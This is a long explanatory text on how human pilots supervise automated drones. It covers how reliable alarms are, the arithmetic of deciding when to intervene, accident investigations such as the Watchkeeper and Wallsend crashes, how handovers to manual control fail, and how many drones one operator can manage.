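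Even that figure may be wrong for routine flights, because the false-alarm rate can change too. The safe flights in these tests also had boxes in the drone's way. When Khatiri and colleagues ran the detector on over 17,000 short stretches flown well clear of obstacles, it flagged only 39, all from flights that were hesitant. This was an easy test, because the detector had been trained on the same data. But if it sounded on only 0.5% of safe routine flights, its predictive value would be about 47%. It might also catch a smaller share of the problems in routine flights. The developer has to measure both rates on the kind of flight the pilot will make.

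### How pilots respond to imperfect alarms

False alarms and misses affect people differently. Researchers use "compliance" for a person's readiness to act when an alarm sounds, and "reliance" for their readiness to attend to other things while it is silent. One would expect false alarms to reduce compliance and misses to reduce reliance.

Dixon and Wickens (2006), in *Automation Reliability in Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Control*, found roughly that pattern in two experiments with 32 and 24 people. The participants flew a simulated drone, searched for targets and watched gauges for system failures. They did worse on the gauges when the alarm system gave false alarms, and worse on the other tasks when it missed failures.

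Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005) added eye tracking to a similar task in *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*. They divided 39 student pilots into four groups. One group had no alarm, one had a perfect alarm, and two had alarms that the researchers rated as 60% reliable. One of these imperfect alarms produced three false alarms and one miss, and the other produced one false alarm and three misses. The pilots knew which kind of error to expect. The table shows results from busy periods, when the pilots were also inspecting a target, and from quieter ones.

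| Measure | No alarm | Perfect alarm | Mostly false alarms | Mostly misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures noticed, busy | 92% | 100% | 42% | 58% |
| Average response time, busy | 11.5 s | 4.8 s | 23.3 s | 14.8 s |
| Delay before first look at gauges, busy | 19 s | 4.5 s | 16 s | 4 s |
| Time spent looking at gauges, quiet | 13% | 5.7% | 11.3% | 18.6% |
| Hidden targets found, quiet | 89% | 82% | 75% | 61% |

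Every group noticed every failure in quiet periods, but in busy periods pilots with either imperfect alarm did worse than pilots with no alarm. Pilots who expected false alarms took 16 seconds to look at the gauges after an alarm, then about seven more to respond, presumably because they were checking whether the alarm was real. Pilots who expected the alarm to miss failures looked at the gauges as soon as it sounded. They also watched the gauges more than pilots without an alarm did, and seem to have found fewer targets as a result, although the differences in targets found could be due to chance.

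The alarm that pilots sometimes ignored was correct far more often than the one in the 20,000-flight example. It detected nine of ten real failures and gave three false alarms, a predictive value of 75%. Pilots might ignore an alarm with a predictive value of 8% even more often. But each group had only about ten pilots, and each pilot faced just ten failures, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

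An experiment with more alarm errors showed that the effects of false alarms and missed failures are not fully separate. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, had 32 students follow a moving target with a joystick while monitoring a gauge that was hard to read. For one group, the alarm gave 32 false alarms in 80 trials but never missed a failure, so silence always meant that nothing had failed. Yet while the alarm was silent, these students followed the target less accurately than students with a perfect alarm, which suggests that they kept checking the gauge. They were also worse than students with no alarm at telling failures from normal readings. Students whose alarm missed 32 of 40 failures were not significantly worse at this than students with no alarm, and they noticed 95% of the failures it missed.

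False alarms therefore did more harm overall in that experiment, but this is not a general rule. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007), student pilots watched for conflicts with other aircraft. They did better with an aid that gave four false alarms for every miss than with one that made as many misses as false alarms. A false traffic alarm may be less annoying than an alarm about a healthy engine, because the other aircraft may still come fairly close.

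These are all old laboratory experiments, and failures were far more common in them than on a real flight. In the one with 80 trials, half contained a failure. Pilots who have never experienced a real failure may trust alarms even less, or may stop watching the gauges.

### The 70% threshold

In 2007, Wickens and Dixon combined 35 results from experiments on aids that diagnose problems. They concluded that people generally do better with an aid than without one if it is right more than about 70% of the time, and worse if it is right less often. The aid's reliability explained 41% of the variation in the results.

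In *Separation Management* (2012), Rein, Masalonis and colleagues repeated the exercise more formally for the FAA, which wanted to know whether a tool for predicting aircraft conflicts was accurate enough to show to more air traffic controllers. From 12 studies, they estimated that the crossover between harming and helping was at 65% reliability, with a 95% confidence interval from 39% to 72%, so an aid that is right half the time could do either. They found no reliable link between performance and the share of hits, the share of false alarms or the predictive value, so none of these has an established minimum.

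The more serious problem is that a tool's measured accuracy depends on which correct answers are counted. Rein and colleagues found that the conflict tool was well above the threshold if they counted every pair of aircraft that it correctly ignored, and below it if they counted none. Most of those pairs were never going to collide, so ignoring them correctly was easy.

Drone alarms have the same problem. The alarm in the 20,000-flight example is right on 95% of flights, well above 70%, yet 92% of its warnings are false. An alarm that never sounded would be right on 99.5% of flights. The 70% figure comes mostly from experiments with frequent failures, so it should not be used to approve an alarm for rare failures.

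The threshold also depends on how well people notice failures without an alarm. The student pilots who had no alarm noticed 92% of failures even when busy, so an aid that was right 60% of the time could not help them much. Wickens and Colcombe add that people may keep using an aid even when they would do better without it.

### More automation and worse recovery

Alarms only inform the pilot, but most drone automation also chooses and carries out actions. In a meta-analysis published online in 2013, researchers in Germany and the US pooled 18 experiments to study how performance changes as automation takes over more of a task. They ranked the conditions in each experiment from least to most automated and measured how closely performance followed that order, on a scale from −1 to 1.

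Normal performance improved with more automation (average correlation 0.51). When the automation broke down completely and people had to do the task by hand, the more automation there had been, the worse they performed (−0.34). Situational awareness also fell as automation increased (−0.29). The trade-off was sharpest where automation went from analysing information to choosing an action, where the correlation for performance after a breakdown was −0.90.

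The last figure is weaker than it looks because only nine of the 18 experiments measured performance after a failure, and the published results suggest that just two of those crossed the boundary. One of the nine was Endsley and Kaber's 1999 experiment, in which performance after a failure hardly followed the ranking (0.03). People recovered worse when the computer had been carrying out the chosen option, but their recovery did not get steadily worse with each added degree of automation.

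The method also ignores effect size, so a small but statistically significant difference counts as much as a disastrous one. Most participants were students. The experiments used complete breakdowns, which are easy to notice, so they show how well people take over, not how long they would take to spot a slow fault. The general direction of the correlations is plausible for drones, but they cannot predict how much worse a supervising pilot would do.

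### Warnings and habits that may help

**Two-stage warnings** separate weak evidence from strong. Suppose the alarm in the example had an amber level for "check" and a red level for "act", and the red level caught 50 of the 100 unsafe flights while sounding on 0.2% of safe ones. About 56% of red warnings would then be for unsafe flights, compared with about 4% of amber ones, so the pilot could treat the two very differently.

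Experiments support this idea less than the arithmetic does. In a dissertation on aircraft-conflict alarms, Colcombe found that grading alerts by likelihood did not make up for the harm done by a low threshold. The confidence labels that Tatasciore and colleagues gave their students did not improve overall decisions either. Making alarms easy to check may work better. In experiments with a simulated chemical plant, published in 2014, people ignored many alarms when the predictive value was low. They ignored far fewer when they could look up whether an alarm was real, but went back to ignoring alarms when they had extra work. A drone alarm could therefore show the reading that triggered it beside the normal value, so that pilots can check it at a glance.

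**Trend displays** counter a pilot's shifting sense of what is normal. A graph that shows the current at the start of the flight beside the present value makes a rise from 20 amps to 26 obvious, however slowly it happened. The baseline has to stay fixed, because a graph that compares the reading only with the previous minute's will show a change of 0.6 amps and hide the fault, just as relying on memory does.

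There is little direct evidence that such displays help drone pilots. One small pilot study used haptic feedback (signals felt rather than seen) to tell operators how well their drones were doing. Continuous feedback seemed to suit gradual problems, such as a drone straying from its course, while a signal triggered at a set threshold seemed to suit single events, such as a late arrival at a target. The researchers called these findings preliminary.

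With scheduled checks, noticing a fault doesn't depend on the pilot happening to look. The interval depends on how fast the fault could grow. If altitude might drift by 0.1 metres a second and the pilot has 6 metres of margin, a check every two minutes is too slow, because the drone could lose 12 metres between checks. A check every 30 seconds would limit the loss to 3 metres, but if each check took ten seconds, it would use a third of the pilot's time. Software or an observer has to handle faults that develop this fast. The pilot can check for slower faults, such as a battery that weakens over ten minutes, at the end of each search line.

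A prompt from the ground station is probably better than relying on the pilot's memory. Hinss and colleagues review experiments in which tired people switched between tasks more easily when they had a cue. Those experiments did not involve drones, and a prompt that appears too often could become another alarm that pilots dismiss.

Active tasks keep the pilot involved. In one experiment that Gawron reviews, people detected 70% of malfunctions when they monitored engine readings themselves, but less than 40% when automation did the monitoring and they had to catch what it missed. Practice at controlling a system may also help people supervise it later. Kessel and Wickens (1982), in *The Transfer of Failure-Detection Skills between Monitoring and Controlling Dynamic Systems*, tested 18 people and found that those who had first controlled a system became better at detecting changes when they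 monitored it. Practice at monitoring did not make people better at detecting changes when they took control.

A pilot can stay active without steering. Gawron describes a test in which 30 maritime students diagnosed faults with one of two support systems. One required them to enter readings from the affected equipment, while the other did the whole diagnosis automatically. Both gave the same advice, but students with the automatic system took more incorrect actions. A drone's ground station could similarly ask the pilot to enter the battery voltage and motor current after each search line. Entering them takes the pilot's eyes off the video, so the drone should be hovering clear of the slope while the pilot does it.

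## Deciding whether to intervene

A pilot who notices that a motor's current has crept up from 20 amps to 26 has to decide how to respond. The options range from watching the screen more closely to switching off the motors in mid-air. The more drastic options are hard or impossible to undo, and most of them depend on equipment that may be causing the problem.

### What each action needs

| Action | What must still work | How it can make things worse |
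|---|---|---|
| Watch more closely | Telemetry or a view of the drone | The drone keeps flying towards the hazard |
| Slow down | Radio link, motors, speed estimate | The drone spends longer over a dangerous place |
| Hover | Link, position estimate, heading, enough thrust for the wind | The drone drifts while the pilot thinks it is still |
| Climb | Link, height reading, thrust, battery | Stronger wind, other aircraft, a longer fall |
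| Return home | Position estimate, heading, stored home point, safe return height, battery, enough speed to beat the wind | The drone flies the wrong way or hits something on the route |
| Land | Height reading, sideways control, clear ground below | The drone comes down on a roof, in water or on people |
| Take manual control | Link, motors, correctly set sticks, a pilot who knows the drone's attitude (its tilt and heading) | The first stick movement sends it the wrong way |
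| Cut the motors | Link, and knowledge of how high the drone is and what is beneath it | The drone falls |

The order is only rough, since landing in an empty field commits the pilot to less than flying home over a town. Pilots also have options between watching and acting. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that a person who disagrees with a drone's reasoning can temporarily lower its autonomy, for example by requiring it to get permission before it starts tracking someone.

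Returning home needs nearly everything on the drone to be working, though it is tempting because it takes only one button. A steady position error has little effect on where the drone lands. If the position estimate was 10 metres off when the drone stored its home point and is still 10 metres off in the same direction, the two errors cancel and the drone lands where it took off. An error that has grown during the flight doesn't cancel, and pilots are usually worried about this kind. Even a steady error can bring the drone too close to a tree on the way back.

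A heading error is worse, because if the compass is wrong by more than 90 degrees, each correction towards home pushes the drone further away. Some drones therefore will not return automatically when they detect that their heading is unreliable. The AAIB, Britain's air accident investigator, reported that a small survey drone in Rugby lost its heading reference to magnetic interference in November 2021 and could not respond to the return command. A message to fly manually appeared, but the drone was out of sight by the time the pilot had read it.

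The home point can also be wrong. After a drone accident in London in February 2020, the AAIB thought the drone had probably not set its home point correctly, although the point looked right on the pilot's screen. Satellite and compass tracking had also been poor from the start. The pilot tried to land at once, then to steer clear of obstructions, but the drone hit a concrete structure.

Wind can prevent a drone from returning even when its navigation works. A drone limited to 5 metres a second, flying into a 6-metre-a-second wind, moves backwards. AAIB's *DJI Matrice M210 Version 1* (2022) describes a drone that lost one of its two batteries shortly after take-off. The software then restricted its top speed. The manual didn't mention this restriction, and the pilot didn't know about it. When the wind exceeded the manufacturer's limit, the screen displayed advice to fly with caution, but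 the right advice was to land as soon as possible. The drone eventually began an automatic landing because its battery was low, and it hit the wall of a house.

A wrong altitude reading can make the flight home the most dangerous part of a mission. *HIFuzz* (Chambers, Vierhauser and colleagues, 2023) reproduces an incident report from the Notre Dame group's own test flights. On 3 August 2023, a drone with a false altitude reading flew home via a waypoint that was alarmingly close to the ground, and the pilot had to take over immediately.

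Manual control works around many of these faults because the pilot can fly without the position estimate, but it can't make up for a broken propeller. In July 2020, a gull attacked a survey drone in Scotland, and the AAIB reports that the attack damaged a propeller. The pilot tried to take control, but the drone fell onto a roof.

### When stopping is worth the cost

Suppose a needless stop costs 1 unit in lost time and battery, and a crash costs 50. Stopping has its own dangers, so give it a 1% chance of causing a crash. If p is the chance of a crash when the pilot does nothing, carrying on costs 50p on average. Stopping costs 1 + 0.01 × 50, or 1.5. The pilot should therefore stop when p exceeds (1 + 0.5)/50, which is 3%. In general, the pilot should act when

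p > c/L + r

where c is the cost of the action, L the cost of a crash and r the action's own crash risk.

The 3% threshold is low enough that the alarm with a predictive value of 8% would justify stopping if every unsafe flight ended in a crash. If only a quarter did, p would be 2% and the pilot should not stop on the alarm alone.

The threshold is lower still for a reversible action with little downside. If hovering for ten seconds means a loss of 0.1, compared with 50 for a crash, and carries a 0.1% crash risk, the threshold is (0.1 + 0.05)/50, or 0.3%. At a 2% chance of a crash, the pilot should therefore hover even though ending the flight isn't justified. If hovering would prevent only half of the crashes, perhaps because a failing motor will fail anyway, the threshold doubles to 0.6%.

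Cutting the motors means losing the whole drone, a loss of 50 units, so it makes sense only when something more valuable is at risk. If the drone is heading for a crowd and hitting somebody would be a loss of 5,000 units, the pilot's threshold for cutting the motors is a 1% chance of hitting somebody (50/5,000), plus the chance that the falling drone hits somebody anyway.

The arithmetic is simple, but the pilot has to guess most of the inputs. No display shows p, and a pilot can't tell a 2% chance of crashing from a 5% chance. The harm a crash would cause changes as the drone passes from a field to a road. The pilot is most likely to misjudge r, because the fault that makes the pilot want to stop may also make stopping dangerous. If a bad position estimate raises the risk of an automatic return from 1% to 5%, the threshold for returning rises from 3% to 7%.

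The original threshold also cannot fall below the risk r, which is 1% here, however harmful a crash would be. With houses below and the harm of a crash set at 500, it falls only to 1.2%. Near this limit, the pilot gains more by finding a safer action than by acting on weaker evidence. It is better for the operator to work this out before take-off and decide then which signs call for a hover and which for a landing.

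### Waiting for more evidence

The pilot can wait only while there is still room to stop. Suppose the search drone is 100 metres from a hillside, flying at 8 metres a second. It needs about 11 metres to brake, its position may be off by 5, and it travels another 8 while the pilot presses the button and the command is sent. That leaves about 76 metres, or nine and a half seconds, which is enough time for a three-second look at the laser altitude. At 40 metres from the hillside, the pilot has only two seconds left, which is too little time for that check.

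Even when there is time for a check, it must be worth the risk of waiting. Suppose the chance of a crash is 5%, and the expected loss is 1.5 if the pilot stops now and 2.5 if the pilot carries on, so stopping now is better. A laser check catches four faults in five and raises a false alarm on one healthy flight in ten. A pilot who uses it stops only if it indicates a fault.

| Outcome after checking | Chance | Cost | Average cost |
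|---|---|---|---|
| Fault found, pilot stops | 4% | 1.5 | 0.06 |
| Fault missed, drone crashes | 1% | 50 | 0.50 |
| False alarm, pilot stops | 9.5% | 1.5 | 0.14 |
| Healthy drone carries on | 85.5% | 0 | 0 |

The total for checking is 0.70, which is 0.80 less than for stopping at once. Checking stops being worthwhile if the wait adds more than 1.6 percentage points (0.80/50) to the chance of a crash, as it easily could near a hillside.

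Hovering first usually avoids this problem, because the drone no longer approaches the slope while the pilot checks the laser. It adds 0.15, including its own risk, which brings the total to 0.85, still well below 1.5. This only works if the drone can hold its position. If the pilot would take the same action whatever the laser reading, there's no reason to check it first.

### Watchkeeper: an engine cut that caused the crash

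The Watchkeeper crew who thought their aircraft was on the grass when it was climbing had very little time to wait. Britain's Defence Safety Authority investigated the loss of the aircraft, WK050, and the Ministry of Defence (2019) released a redacted report after a freedom-of-information request.

The June 2018 flight was the fourth of six planned for a captaincy course. Five people were in the ground station, including two pilots, an instructor and a spare pilot. With crosswind gusts of up to 15 knots (8 metres a second), the first pilot decided to land early. Lynch and colleagues report that this pilot located the manual abort button and told the second pilot that they did not intend to use it.

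The aircraft came down beyond its touchdown point and veered right. As its landing system started an automatic go-around (a climb for another landing attempt), the crew were discussing which side of the runway it was on. The second pilot said left, then corrected this to right, which air traffic control confirmed. All of this was consistent with an aircraft rolling off the runway.

When the video showed grass, the second pilot gave the code words for an abort. The first pilot pressed the abort button, but nothing happened because the aircraft had already aborted. The spare pilot said "engine cut", and the first pilot pressed the engine-cut button twice. The aircraft came down about 900 metres beyond its landing point.

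The official report, quoted in UAS Vision's *Report Reveals Watchkeeper Crashed into Tree near Aberporth*, concludes that the aircraft crashed because the crew cut the engine. It says that if they had done nothing, the aircraft would have finished its go-around and could have tried to land again.

Cutting the engine quickly would have made sense if the aircraft had been on the grass, but cutting it in flight would have been a much worse mistake than leaving it running on the ground. Suppose the crew were 90% sure the aircraft was on the ground. Cutting the engine then had a one in ten chance of dropping an airborne aircraft, so it was worth doing only if an engine left running on the grass would do at least a ninth as much harm as a crash. The crew could have greatly reduced their uncertainty by glancing at the altitude or flight mode.

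Crews still shouldn't assume the automation is right. At the same airport in October 2014, another Watchkeeper made the opposite error. Shephard Media's *Watchkeeper report details crash factors* reports that the aircraft's system registered a landing while still on final approach and pitched the aircraft into the ground. A crew who knew about that accident had good reason to be ready to intervene.

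### Wallsend: no manual takeover

AAIB's *DJI M600 Pro* (2020) describes a crew who did not take over when they needed to. On 13 December 2019, a 12.8-kilogram, six-rotor drone took off to survey a construction site in Wallsend, in north-east England. When it was about 65 feet (20 metres) above the ground, its satellite-derived heading did not match its compass heading. It switched from automatic flight to attitude mode, in which it stays level and holds its altitude but drifts with the wind.

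The pilot saw the error message and pressed "return to home" several times, but the same error had disabled that function. The drone drifted away at about 13 knots (6.7 metres a second) and within ten seconds had gone behind a line of trees. It kept its altitude, but the land rose beneath it. 75 seconds after the error, it hit the roof of a house and fell into the garden, where there was nobody.

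The radio link worked throughout, so the drone would have responded to the control sticks, but nobody moved them. Flying it back against the wind in the first ten seconds might well have saved it. The AAIB thought a safe landing was unlikely after that, because the pilot could no longer judge the drone's position, heading or height. Climbing would at least have kept it clear of the rising ground for longer.

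The same pilot had recovered this drone from the same mode a few weeks earlier. On that flight the pilot was already using the sticks when the satellite position failed, so didn't have to switch suddenly from watching to flying. Two incidents with one pilot are limited evidence, but the comparison is useful because the drone and mode were also the same. Neither the pilot nor the observer had practised emergencies since their training in 2018, and British rules didn't require them to.

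At Docklands, the crew intervened too late. According to the ATSB's timeline, their order to hold reached the light-show drones 37 seconds after the drones had set off over the harbour.

At both Wallsend and West Wales, a pilot pressed a button and saw no response. At Wallsend the function was unavailable, and at West Wales the aircraft was already doing what the pilot wanted, so repeating the command could not have helped in either case. The pilot at West Wales then gave a harsher command, which destroyed the aircraft. When a command seems to do nothing, the pilot should check the flight mode and any error message before choosing another command.

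### How long a takeover takes

These accidents show how much time pilots had, but not how much they need. Few controlled studies have measured drone pilots taking over after watching for a long time. Most takeover experiments involve drivers of partly automated cars, who can feel the vehicle move and are already facing the road. Laboratory research on automation doesn't provide a takeover time that drone operators could safely plan around either.

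The ATSB warns that in a fly-away a pilot may have only a few seconds to avoid an accident. It adds that the right response depends on the fault. Attitude mode may help after a compass failure, while after a lost signal the drone's built-in return function is the last defence. A pilot can spend all of those seconds working out which fault has occurred. Reading the screen also takes the pilot's eyes off the drone, as the Rugby pilot found. An observer who keeps watching the drone and calls out its direction would partly make up for this.

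Radio and video delay add to the total, and they matter far more for some actions than others. Suppose the video is half a second old and a command takes a tenth of a second to arrive. For a single command such as "hold", the pilot faces this 0.6-second delay once, and the autopilot then handles the fine control on board with no radio delay.

When a pilot steers manually, the delay affects every correction. A pilot who sees the drone sliding right pushes the stick left, sees no change for 0.6 seconds and pushes harder. The drone then responds too strongly, and the pilot has to reverse the correction, which also takes effect late. Over a satellite link, these overcorrections can become unmanageable. If the drone can still hold position, ordering it to hover is therefore usually better than steering manually. If it can't, small stick movements with a pause after each are safer than large ones.

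### How handovers fail

The Notre Dame group and colleagues in Austria have tried to find handover failures before they cause accidents. In *Hazard Analysis for Human-on-the-Loop Interactions in sUAS Systems*, Vierhauser, Islam and colleagues (2021) identified the points in a flight where a person and a drone interact, then built trees of the possible hazards at each one. They compared the trees with recent incidents and asked six experts to use them on planned missions. The trees covered a wide variety of uses and helped the experts think of hazards, but they can't show how a particular drone will react when someone moves a switch at the wrong moment.

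HIFuzz tests pilot actions by adapting fuzzing, a method in which software testers feed a program many varied inputs until something breaks. Here the inputs are actions such as moving the throttle, changing the flight mode or cutting the motors at different stages of a flight.

One motive was a near-accident the group had seen in spring 2023. A drone crossed a geofence for which the pilot had set no response, dropped into a manual mode and climbed to 734 feet, far above the legal limit of 400. The pilot had left the throttle just above neutral, which had no effect under automatic control but made the drone climb in the manual mode. The pilot then lost track of the drone's path and reacted late.

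Chambers and colleagues started with about 160,000 possible combinations of settings and actions. They ran 700 in simulation with software playing the pilot, grouped the results, and chose 29 for a person to repeat with a real handheld controller and a simulated drone. Four researchers classed 19 of the outcomes as problematic. The team deliberately picked abnormal results, so this isn't a failure rate for ordinary handovers.

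Five of the 29 involved wrongly set sticks. The autopilot required the throttle to be fully down before take-off, but a pilot taking over in flight needed it in the middle. The team had asked pilots to move it to the middle during take-off. They nearly always did, but often left it slightly off-centre because they were supervising several drones at once. A reminder would have added to their workload, so the team changed the software to allow take-off with the throttle in the middle and added a warning for when it is not centred.

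In some tests, the onboard software did not respond to the pilot's commands and steered against them. In three of these tests, the pilot pressed the switch that should stop the motors. One drone landed immediately, another flew back to its launch point, and the third received conflicting commands from the pilot and its own software until it crashed. The controller also had a switch position that returned control to the drone's computer, after which the drone no longer responded to the sticks.

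A handover could go wrong because of its timing alone. In one test, the pilot switched to a manual mode while the drone was climbing quickly. The mode was legitimate, but unlike a position-holding mode, it didn't stop the drone's existing motion. The drone reached a height of 377 metres and was more than 550 metres away before the tester ordered it to land.

An Australian incident in June 2020 resembles these tests. Dowling (2022), in *Drone pilots warned to expect the ‘unexpected’ with UAVs*, describes a pilot who had landed an aircraft and meant to taxi it to the hangar, but hadn't fully switched off the automatic mode. Adding throttle triggered the aircraft's "abort landing" function, which applied full power and overrode attempts to slow down. As the aircraft taxied towards people, the pilot kept flicking the mode switch until the aircraft responded, and steered it into a fence.

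HIFuzz offers little evidence on whether pilots would choose well on their own. Two of the team's researchers ran the simulator tests, and a phone app told the one at the controls what to do and when. The team had also tried very few of the fixes in real flight.

A newer proposal from Notre Dame and Imperial College London, *A Model for Mediating Multi-Modal Human Intent into Safe Maneuvers for UAVs* (Nelson, Alrajeh and colleagues, 2026), limits the damage a bad command can do. It treats a pilot's order as a request. When paired with a pilot, the drone turns to face them, and "right" means the pilot's right, so the pilot doesn't have to work out the drone's heading. A typical request moves the drone at most 1 metre sideways or half a metre up or down. The software checks the path against terrain, other drones and speed limits. If the full move is unsafe, it checks a shorter one, and it rejects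 the request if no move is safe. It keeps checking while the drone moves and can interrupt the move with an emergency hold.

This check would catch a careless "go left" towards a tree, and spoken and on-screen requests have worked in the laboratory. But the drone also blocks requests when its confidence in its position or terrain model is too low. That is sensible for small adjustments near people, yet low confidence in the position is a common reason to intervene. The emergency hold may also need the position estimate. A pilot would still need a separate way to take manual control, and enough recent practice to use it.

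## Supervising several drones at once

A pilot who supervises several drones cannot watch any of them all the time. Suppose the search for the hiker grows to five drones, each covering its own strip of the valley. While the pilot checks a possible sighting by one drone, the other four fly unwatched. By the time the pilot turns to the next drone, its position, battery level and perhaps its flight mode have changed. The pilot has to work out what happened before judging whether the drone is safe.

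### How many drones one pilot can handle

Researchers call the number of robots that one person can manage the fan-out. The simplest estimate needs two times. The neglect time is how long a drone can safely fly without attention, and the handling time is how long the pilot spends on it at each visit. Then

fan-out = neglect time/handling time + 1

If a drone can safely go 300 seconds without attention and each visit takes 30 seconds, the fan-out is 300/30 + 1, or 11. While the first drone flies unattended, the pilot can visit ten others and get back to it just in time.

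This leaves the pilot no spare time and assumes that each drone needs help exactly on schedule. A corrected formula adds waiting time to the handling time. Waiting time includes the time a drone queues while the pilot is busy and the time the pilot needs to regain awareness of it. If these total 45 seconds, the fan-out drops to 300/75 + 1, or 5.

Even five may be too many. Suppose 20 of the 45 seconds are spent regaining awareness, so that each visit takes 50 seconds of the pilot's time. Five drones then keep the pilot busy for only 250 seconds in every 375. But if each drone needs help at random, once every 300 seconds on average, there is about a 49% chance that another will need help during a given visit. Queueing time also grows as drones are added, so a figure measured with three drones is too low for ten.

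The neglect time is the hardest input to estimate, because it depends on where the drone is. Over open moorland it may be several minutes. A drone flying at 8 metres a second towards a hillside 40 metres away has a neglect time of less than five seconds if its terrain model is wrong. The corrected formula then gives a fan-out of about 1, so the pilot should keep their attention on that drone and have the others hover somewhere safe.

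### When several drones need help together

The formula also assumes that drones need help one at a time. But drones in the same valley fly in the same wind, use the same satellite signals, and usually run the same software, so they often need help at the same time.

Suppose a pilot supervises five drones, and each needs urgent help in one minute out of 100. If their problems are independent, two or more drones will need help in the same minute about once in 1,000 minutes. If half of each drone's problems instead come from a cause that affects all five, each drone needs help as often as before, but the pilot faces simultaneous emergencies about five times as often, and nearly all of them involve all five drones.

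If each visit takes 50 seconds, the pilot would reach the fifth drone 200 seconds after the trouble began. If a drifting drone needs help within a minute, the pilot would reach only two in time.

A single command to the whole group avoids the queue if every drone can carry it out. At Docklands, the light-show drones received the order to hold position, but their motors were too weak to hold them in place against the wind. Hovering is also a poor response to bad satellite reception, because it depends on the position estimate. The operator therefore needs a separate group action for each shared problem, such as landing early when the wind rises.

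One advantage of watching several drones is that a pilot can treat trouble with one as a warning about the rest. At both Pendleton and Tolleson, the second drone crashed minutes after the first. A pilot responsible for both, with a rule to stop the others after any unexplained loss, might have saved the second.

### Porat's experiments with experienced operators

Much of the evidence on how many drones one person can manage comes from laboratory simulations with military personnel. *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems* (Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues, 2016) reports the most detailed set of these studies. The displays used at the start of that work are now out of date, but the studies show that the number depends strongly on the display and the task.

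In the first study, five reserve soldiers with four to seven years of experience monitored the condition of simulated drones. At first, they had to compare each drone's 13 readings with a paper checklist and could see only one drone's readings at a time. The researchers then improved the display in steps, at least a month apart.

| Display | Drones | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Paper checklist | 5 | 5 minutes to check one drone, 13 to find the source of a fault |
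| All drones on screen, abnormal readings marked | 5, then 10 | 2 minutes to check one drone, 5 seconds to detect most faults |
| Readings grouped into four indicators per drone | 10 to 20 | Similar times, but a feeling of losing control once the 17th drone was added |
| One icon per drone, with an alert for leaving the route | 10 to 20 | Route errors noticed in 5 seconds instead of 3 minutes; 15 to 17 drones supervised |
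| Trend graphs added | 10 to 20 | Source of a fault found within 5 minutes in 95% of cases; up to 10 drones supervised |

Porat and colleagues conclude that an experienced person can supervise up to 15 drones efficiently. But the number fell to 10 when operators had trend graphs, because they spent more time tracing each fault and could not get to them all. So 15 is a reasonable figure if operators only need to notice that something is wrong, but it is too high if they also need to find the cause.

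The same five men used every display in the same order, so practice may account for some of the improvement. Porat and colleagues do not report how many faults occurred, so readers cannot calculate how often an operator missed one. The five-second detection times depended on the software marking a reading as abnormal, which it might not do for a slow drift in the position estimate.

Operators managed far fewer drones when they also had to use the video. In the second study, ten experienced operators followed a moving vehicle through a city. They kept the camera locked on the vehicle 42% of the time with two linked drones and 31% of the time with one. The second drone flew itself into position relative to the first, so the operator had only one camera to control.

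The researchers then gave the same ten people three drones to guard a building, follow a suspicious vehicle and scan a shoreline. Each scenario lasted four minutes and contained eight events, no two at the same time. Seven people gave up before the end, and the other three finished with only partial success.

In a third study, single operators and teams used drones to watch one building. Six people took part in the comparison with two drones, eight with three and five with four. One person with two drones missed 2% of the vehicles that left the building, the same as a team of two. With three drones, a single operator missed 3% even with extra software tools, while a team of three missed 1%. With four drones, the single operators felt lost, and some stopped looking at the fourth.

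The team of three reported the same vehicle more than once in 25% of cases, compared with 8% for the single operator. The team also took 13 minutes to settle into the task, while the single operator took three and a half. A second pilot could help with the search, but the two would need to agree in advance who watches which drone.

### What happens as drones are added

*A Cyber-Physical-Human System for One-to-Many UAS Operations* (Planke, Lim and colleagues, 2020) describes an Australian experiment in which five aerospace students looked for wildfires with simulated drones, in a single 30-minute mission that became harder as it went on. The students began with three drones, received more after 10 and 20 minutes, and ended with more than six. They also had to keep each drone fuelled, in radio contact and able to determine its position reliably.

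Afterwards, the students rated their workload at an average of 2.9 for the first ten minutes, 5.9 for the next ten and 7.8 for the last. Their ratings of their own situational awareness fell from 9.6 to 6.2 and then to 4.0. Unfinished maintenance tasks also built up, which is better evidence than the ratings because it comes from the flight logs. However, tiredness may have contributed, because every student went through the phases in the same order, and the search area also grew with the number of drones.

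Planke and colleagues noticed three reasons why the students sometimes failed to take over when a drone needed intervention. Some were busy with another task, some had so much on the screen that they overlooked the drone, and some assumed the automation would fix the problem. More alerts might help students who overlooked the drone, but would do little for those who had seen the problem and left it to the software.

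Planke and colleagues describe the mission's complexity as growing exponentially with the number of drones, mainly because the drones interact. If they interact in pairs, the growth is slower than exponential but still steep. Three drones form three pairs and six form 15, so going from three drones to six multiplies the possible conflicts by five.

Grouping the drones into teams reduced the students' workload, since they could send a whole team to a new area with one instruction. Students seemed to keep better track of the mission this way. Those who kept directing drones individually said they did not trust the automation, which they found neither transparent nor reliable enough. Even students who used teams had to go back to directing single drones to fix faults or pinpoint a fire.

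Automation can also take over part of the mission itself. In *Teammates Instead of Tools* (Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues, 2022), 49 people each worked with four simulated drones that photographed soldiers. In one condition, people classified every soldier as friend, enemy or neutral without advice. In the others, the drones suggested a classification, filled it in for the person to confirm, or recorded it and let the person change it. This design can test how best to divide the work between a person and four drones, but not how many drones a person can manage.

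Rebensky and colleagues analysed results from 41 of these people. They left out two because of limited English, and six because their trust in the drones, or their tendency to take photographs themselves, was unusually high or low. Leaving out unusual people is a common way to get cleaner averages, but unusual people matter for safety, because a delivery company with a hundred supervisors will probably employ a few who trust the software almost completely.

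These experiments don't support a single ratio of drones to supervisors. Fifteen, three and two drones per supervisor are all defensible for different jobs. None of the experiments was long enough to include hours of uneventful flight followed by a sudden emergency. There is also little evidence from real operations in which researchers counted both the total faults and the ones supervisors missed.

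### Catching up after an interruption

Switching from one drone to another can make a pilot slower and less accurate, even when nothing has gone wrong. Hinss and colleagues review an experiment in which 33 people worked for two hours on a task whose rule sometimes changed. They became slower and less accurate over time, and the rule changes disrupted their performance more. Another experiment found no such link between tiredness and switching, so it is uncertain how much harder tiredness makes switching.

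Time to prepare makes the switch itself quicker. In one of the experiments, people responded faster after a change when they had a longer pause beforehand, although the pause and response together took longer. A ground station could help the pilot prepare during time that would otherwise be wasted. For example, while the pilot waits for one drone to finish climbing, the station could display "Next: drone 4, battery 52%, returning".

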